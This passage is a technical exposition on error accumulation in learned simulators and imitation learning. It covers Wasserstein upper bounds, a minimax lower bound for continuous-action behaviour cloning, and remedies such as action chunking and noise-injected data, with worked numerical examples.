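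$$\bar\Delta=\sup_t\Delta_t ,$$

so one number covers the whole horizon. It gives no information about when the largest error occurs. In the earlier autoregressive example that started at 1,000, the error rose to about 41 and then fell towards 1.11, so the worst step was 37 times as bad as the long run.

For the worst case over *starting laws*, let $\mu$ be any distribution that the real and the learned rollout share at the start. Pairing the two rollouts from each starting state separately gives

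$$W(\mu P^n,\mu Q^n)\le\int W\big(P^n(x,\cdot),Q^n(x,\cdot)\big)\,\mu(dx).$$

Starting from a distribution over states can't give a larger error than starting from the worst single state in it. A test that averages over many starts can hide how large the error from that state is. If one start in 1,000 leads to an error of 1 and the others to none, the average error is 0.001.

The last sense is worst case over *problems in a class*, which statisticians call *minimax*. Each learning method is judged by its error on the problem in the class where it does worst, and the minimax error is the lowest such error any method can achieve. This describes what can be learned from a given kind of data, whereas the other three senses describe one trained model.

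### What an upper bound is good for

The theorem of Zhou and colleagues uses three constants. A difference between two latent states shrinks by a factor $\rho<1$ per update, a difference between two inputs adds at most $L_x$ times itself, and $L_P$ limits how strongly the best model's forecast reacts to its latent state. Let $E_t$ be the average distance between the two models' latent states, $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$ the largest one-step forecast error over latent states, and $\varepsilon_f$ the error of the learned update rule. The triangle inequality then gives

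$$\Delta_t\le L_P E_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{\text{gen}},\qquad E_t\le\rho E_{t-1}+L_x\Delta_t+\varepsilon_f .$$

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives the familiar recursion, with $K=\rho+L_PL_x$. The error levels off if $K<1$, which the paper writes as $\kappa=L_PL_x/(1-\rho)<1$. If both models start from the same latent state, the result is

$$\bar\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}+\frac{L_P}{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_f\Big).$$

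With $\rho=0.6$, $L_P=1$, $L_x=0.2$, $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_f=0.004$, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 0.04.

This kind of bound gives a developer a sufficient condition for stability and a short list of quantities to control. Zhou and colleagues apply it by rescaling the network's weight matrices during training, monitoring the contraction factor on rollouts and restarting training if the factor exceeds a threshold. They suggest keeping $\kappa$ between 0.5 and 0.8, because a smaller value would make the model less flexible.

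They also call $\kappa<1$ necessary for any meaningful guarantee, which is true of a guarantee for every horizon but too strong for a short forecast. If $L_x$ rises to 0.5 in the example, $\kappa$ is 1.25 and $K$ is 1.1, yet the recursion still limits the error at step ten to 0.13. One of their two tests forecasts no more than ten days ahead.

Third, a bound gives a horizon beyond which it guarantees nothing. If no two states are more than 1 apart, $\delta_n$ cannot exceed 1 for any model. With $K=1.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the geometric sum is 0.98 at step 25 and 1.09 at step 26, so from step 26 on the bound would hold even for a model chosen at random. The table shows how this horizon depends on $K$ when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

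| $K$ | First step at which the bound is empty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 70 |
| 1.05 | 37 |
| 1.1 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 |

An empty bound is not evidence of a large error, because a $K$ above 1 permits growth but does not require it.

A bound can also lose its practical value before it becomes vacuous. If the influence of the true system's starting state fades over time, a forecast that ignores the current state and draws from a long record of past states has an error that falls towards zero as the horizon grows. A bound of 0.5 on the model's error at step 20 may then be weaker than the bound for this forecast, which uses no model.

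The theorem of Zhou and colleagues measures the distance to the best model the architecture allows, not to real sales. If every model the architecture allows misses a seasonal peak, all the errors in the theorem can be zero while the forecast is wrong. Zhou and colleagues want whole sales paths so that they can predict when sales will peak, but a small $\bar\Delta$ does not guarantee an accurate date for the peak. If sales peak at 100 in week 5 and reach 99.9 in week 20, an error of 0.2 can move the predicted peak by 15 weeks.

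### Equal bounds, unequal errors

Let the true system be a random walk whose steps are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A draws its steps with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 1. Model B draws them with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.01. For two Gaussians on a line, the Wasserstein-2 distance (the root-mean-square version) is

$$W_2=\sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2},$$

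so both models have a one-step error of exactly 0.01 at every state. All three kernels have Lipschitz constant 1, because two copies that receive the same noise keep their distance. The recursion holds for $W_2$ as well, so both models have the same bound after 100 steps, which is 1.

After 100 steps, the true distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Model A has mean 1 and standard deviation 10, so its error is 1.0, which equals the bound. Model B has mean 0 and standard deviation 10.1, so its error is 0.1. A's error grows in proportion to $n$ because its mistakes are all in the same direction. B adds slightly too much variance at each step, and its error grows only like $\sqrt n$.

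The bound can also rank two models in the wrong order. If model B has a standard deviation of 1.05, its one-step error is 0.05. Its bound at step 100 is 5, five times A's, but its actual error is 0.5, half of A's. A is more accurate only before step 25, but its bound is lower at every horizon.

Log loss also ranks the original pair incorrectly. The KL divergence per step is about 0.00005 for model A and 0.0001 for the version of model B with standard deviation 1.01, so training by log loss would favor A, even though A drifts ten times as far by step 100. Like the maximum, the average of one-step errors doesn't show whether successive errors point in the same direction.

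Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, computed a bound of this type for trained image generators. Their models turn noise into an image in many small steps, each following a learned velocity that depends on the current state, so generating a single image is itself a rollout. The bound is the root-mean-square velocity error multiplied by $\exp\big(\int_0^1L_t\,dt\big)$, the continuous-time version of a product of Lipschitz constants. On a dataset of celebrity faces, they estimated the exponential factor at 24.29.

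The resulting bounds on $W_2$ ranged from 1,470 to 1,700. Under the ideal flow for the same data, two trajectories that start from unrelated noise are on average only about 80 apart along the way, so the bounds are far too loose to be informative. A model trained on a balanced subset of the images scored better on image quality than the model trained on all of them (22.8 against 24.2, lower is better), but its bound was higher (1,510 against 1,470). The largest bound did belong to the model with the most drastic change, which was trained without half of the image clusters. Briq and colleagues conclude that comparing two models by their upper bounds is meaningless.

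The reference velocity came from a formula that would reproduce the training images if followed exactly, so part of the measured velocity error may be what lets the network produce new faces. Briq and colleagues also used the network's median slope instead of its largest, so a true worst-case bound would be even higher.

### A limit on every learner

An upper bound limits how badly a given model can do, while a lower bound over a class of problems limits how well any learner can do on the hardest problem in that class. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie, proves a lower bound for continuous control in which error grows exponentially with the horizon, even in a setting where such growth seems unlikely.

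The learner has $n$ recordings of an expert controlling a deterministic system, but no data on how the system responds to other actions. The system is stable both under the expert's control and with no control. If two copies start in different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. In the earlier notation, $P$ is the system under the expert's control, so the effect of its starting state fades exponentially.

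The core of the proof is a pair of systems with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and two control inputs, $u$ and $v$. For one choice of the paper's parameter they are

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x'=1.4x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=-0.6x+0.2y+v,$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x'=-0.9x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=0.2y+v .$$

The expert for system 1 sets $u=-1.4x-0.6y$ and $v=0.6x$. The expert for system 2 sets $u=0.9x-0.6y$ and $v=0$. Under its own expert, each system takes $x$ to 0 after one step and shrinks $y$ by a factor of five.

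The informative recordings all start at $x=0$ and stay there. On those states both experts play $u=-0.6y$ and $v=0$, so the recordings are identical and can't be used to distinguish the systems. A smooth imitator that has learned the recorded behaviour plays roughly $u=ax-0.6y$ near the origin, and the data don't determine $a$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.4+a$ in system 1 and by $a-0.9$ in system 2. System 1 is stable only if $a$ lies between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and system 2 only if it lies between $-0.1$ and $1.9$, so no value of $a$ stabilizes both. With the best compromise, $a=-0.25$, $|x|$ grows by 15% per step in both systems, so a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

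Imitation can destabilise a system that is stable when left alone. In system 1 without control, a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and the lower $y$ then pulls $x$ back. The expert cancels the pull of $y$ on $x$ because it corrects $x$ directly. An imitator that copies the cancellation but not the correction leaves nothing to pull $x$ back.

The remaining ingredient is a source of small deviations in $x$. Half of the starting states lie in a separate region, where the right action is a nonlinear function that the learner can only estimate. Its estimation error $\epsilon_n$ moves the state slightly off $x=0$ at the first step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some learner can bring the error on the expert's data down to the order of $\epsilon_n$, while every learner that returns a *simple* policy has an execution error of at least the order of

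$$\min\Big\{1.05^H\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

on at least one problem in the class. A simple policy is smooth, has no memory and adds either no noise or the same noise in every state. $L$ and $M$ limit its slope and curvature. If $\epsilon_n$ falls like $1/n$, ten times as many recordings allow only 47 more steps before the exponential term reaches the same size.

This is a small teacher-forced error combined with a large own-output error, as in the earlier pair of models that agreed on the data and differed just outside it. The new result is that no training method can avoid it, even one that is given the cost to minimise. The horizon-free guarantee for log loss does not help, because it relies on the imitator often choosing exactly the expert's action, and an estimate of a continuous action is almost always slightly off.

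However, the theorem is worst case over problems. A learner that happens to choose $a=-1.4$ is perfect in system 1 and multiplies $x$ by $-2.3$ in system 2. Every simple learner fails on some problem in the class, but the theorem doesn't show how often real tasks resemble that problem.

A worst-case bound for imitation also does not carry over directly to a learned simulator, because an imitator chooses only the action and the unknown system determines the rest of the step. Someone who trains a simulator chooses the whole kernel $Q$ and can make it contract, which is enough to bound the error when the teacher-forced error is small.

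If the system may be unstable without control, a stronger theorem shows that the gap grows like $2^H$ for every learner, even one with memory and arbitrary randomness. The proof needs a state whose dimension grows with the logarithm of the horizon and is about 43 for 100 steps.

### Ways around the lower bound

Each restriction on simple policies matters. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system, $x'=\pm1.5x+u$, where the learner does not know the sign. Whatever its slope, a smooth deterministic policy enlarges deviations by a factor of at least 1.5 per step for one of the two signs, so a deviation of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 12 steps.

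A time-dependent policy can alternate between $u=-1.5x$ and $u=1.5x$. One of these cancels the deviation exactly, and the other triples it, at most once before the cancellation. A policy can also pick between them at random at each step, and it then fails only if it picks the wrong one five times in a row, which has probability 1/32. This random policy is not simple, because the size of its randomness depends on the state. Diffusion policies, which generate actions with a diffusion model, can in principle represent this kind of randomness.

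The paper's simulations used the difficult system from the proof. For ordinary behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss, the rollout cost increased during training while the validation loss fell. Diffusion policies did better. Policies that generated and executed blocks of four or eight actions did better still, and their error did not grow exponentially. Random inputs and no input started worse but eventually beat every learned policy, because the system is stable when left alone. The simulations show that a standard method fails in practice on the constructed system, but they don't show how common such systems are.

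*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for two of these ways of avoiding the worst case. Its first theorem covers *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state, chooses a block of actions and completes the block before observing the state again. During a block, the policy cannot react badly to a deviation, and the system's own stability shrinks the deviation.

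As a simplified illustration, suppose that each new observation can enlarge a deviation tenfold and that each step without feedback shrinks it by 20%. Blocks of 11 steps are then long enough to offset the enlargement, and blocks of 21 steps would offset a hundredfold enlargement. The required block length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. With blocks at least that long, the error in the rollout is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon.

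The policy has to execute the block as well as predict it. On a simulated robot task in which an arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 recordings and varied how many predicted actions the robot executed before observing again. Executing slightly longer blocks greatly raised the success rate, while the length of the prediction mattered much less. The theorem also requires a system that is stable without feedback. In robotics, this stability usually comes from a low-level controller that tracks target positions. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues say that chunking is not a universal solution.

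For unstable systems, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the system executes them, but record the action the expert intended. In the two-system example, noise in $u$ pushes $x$ away from 0, and the next recorded action contains either $-1.4x$ or $0.9x$, which identifies the system. The noise moves the state in the same directions as an imitator's mistakes would, so the recordings show how the expert responds to those deviations.

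Some of the recordings must be noise-free, because noise changes the average path of a nonlinear system. A policy trained only on noisy recordings keeps an error that depends on the noise level, however many recordings there are. On a simulated running robot, this single round of noisy data performed about as well as methods that collect new data after each round of training, such as DAgger.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* shows that the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only linearly with the horizon if the expert's own states are spread out smoothly in every direction at each step after the first.

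### Measuring the constants

To apply an upper bound to a real model, a developer needs numbers for $\varepsilon$ and $K$, and both are hard to get.

The one-step error compares two distributions for the same current state, but real data usually contain one outcome per state. Suppose someone records 10,000 changes, each $+1$ or $-1$, and no starting state occurs twice. In one world, each change is a fair coin toss. In another, a fixed but very irregular rule determines the change from the starting state. The recordings look the same in both. A model that tosses a fair coin has $\varepsilon=0$ in the first world and $\varepsilon=1$ in the second. To tell the two worlds apart, we have to assume that similar states have similar outcomes, which is an assumption about $K_P$, the other constant in the bound.

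A developer whose simulator can restart from the same state can draw many real outcomes, but in high dimensions the measured distance between real and model samples can stay above zero even for a perfect model. Suppose states are spread uniformly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any coordinate. The points within $r$ of one sample fill at most $(2r)^{10}$ of the cube, so a million samples leave at least half of the cube more than 0.117 away from all of them. If a perfect model produces another million samples, at least half of these on average lie that far from every real sample, so the measured distance is at least about 0.059 on average.

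That is six times the error of 0.01 that the developer might want to detect. Lowering this floor to 0.01 would take about 48 trillion samples in ten dimensions, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. Real states often lie close to a much lower-dimensional set, which reduces the samples needed, but it is hard to measure by how much.

Comparing one coordinate at a time avoids the problem, because the Wasserstein distance on a line is easy to estimate by sorting both samples. Each comparison gives a lower bound on the full distance, by the dual form. A developer can therefore use these comparisons to show that a model is bad, but not that it is good.

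Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate for a different reason. Testing pairs of states can miss the steepest region if it is small, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a rule on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope 0.9 everywhere except on a stretch of length 0.001, where the slope is 50. A thousand random test points all miss that stretch 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.9.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the network's constant, but the bound is often far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together they leave every state unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

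Even the exact global constant may overstate how fast differences grow in a rollout. The rule with the steep stretch has $K=50$, but in a rollout that avoids that stretch, every difference shrinks by 10% per step.

Developers often enforce or assume a constant because measuring it is difficult. Zhou and colleagues can check $\rho$ and $L_x$ from their network's weights. But their third constant, $L_P$, describes the best model the architecture allows. Nobody has that model, so they can only influence $L_P$ through design choices.

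*Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* assumes a contraction factor $\rho$ below 1 without measuring it. The improvement it reports with more training noise could therefore have come from a smaller one-step error, with $\rho$ unchanged. If the paper's simulator also rebuilds its context from its own last four frames, the assumption becomes $\rho+L_cL_C<1$, where $L_c$ is the sensitivity of the transition to the context and $L_C$ is the sensitivity of the context to the history. This condition has the same form as that of Zhou and colleagues.
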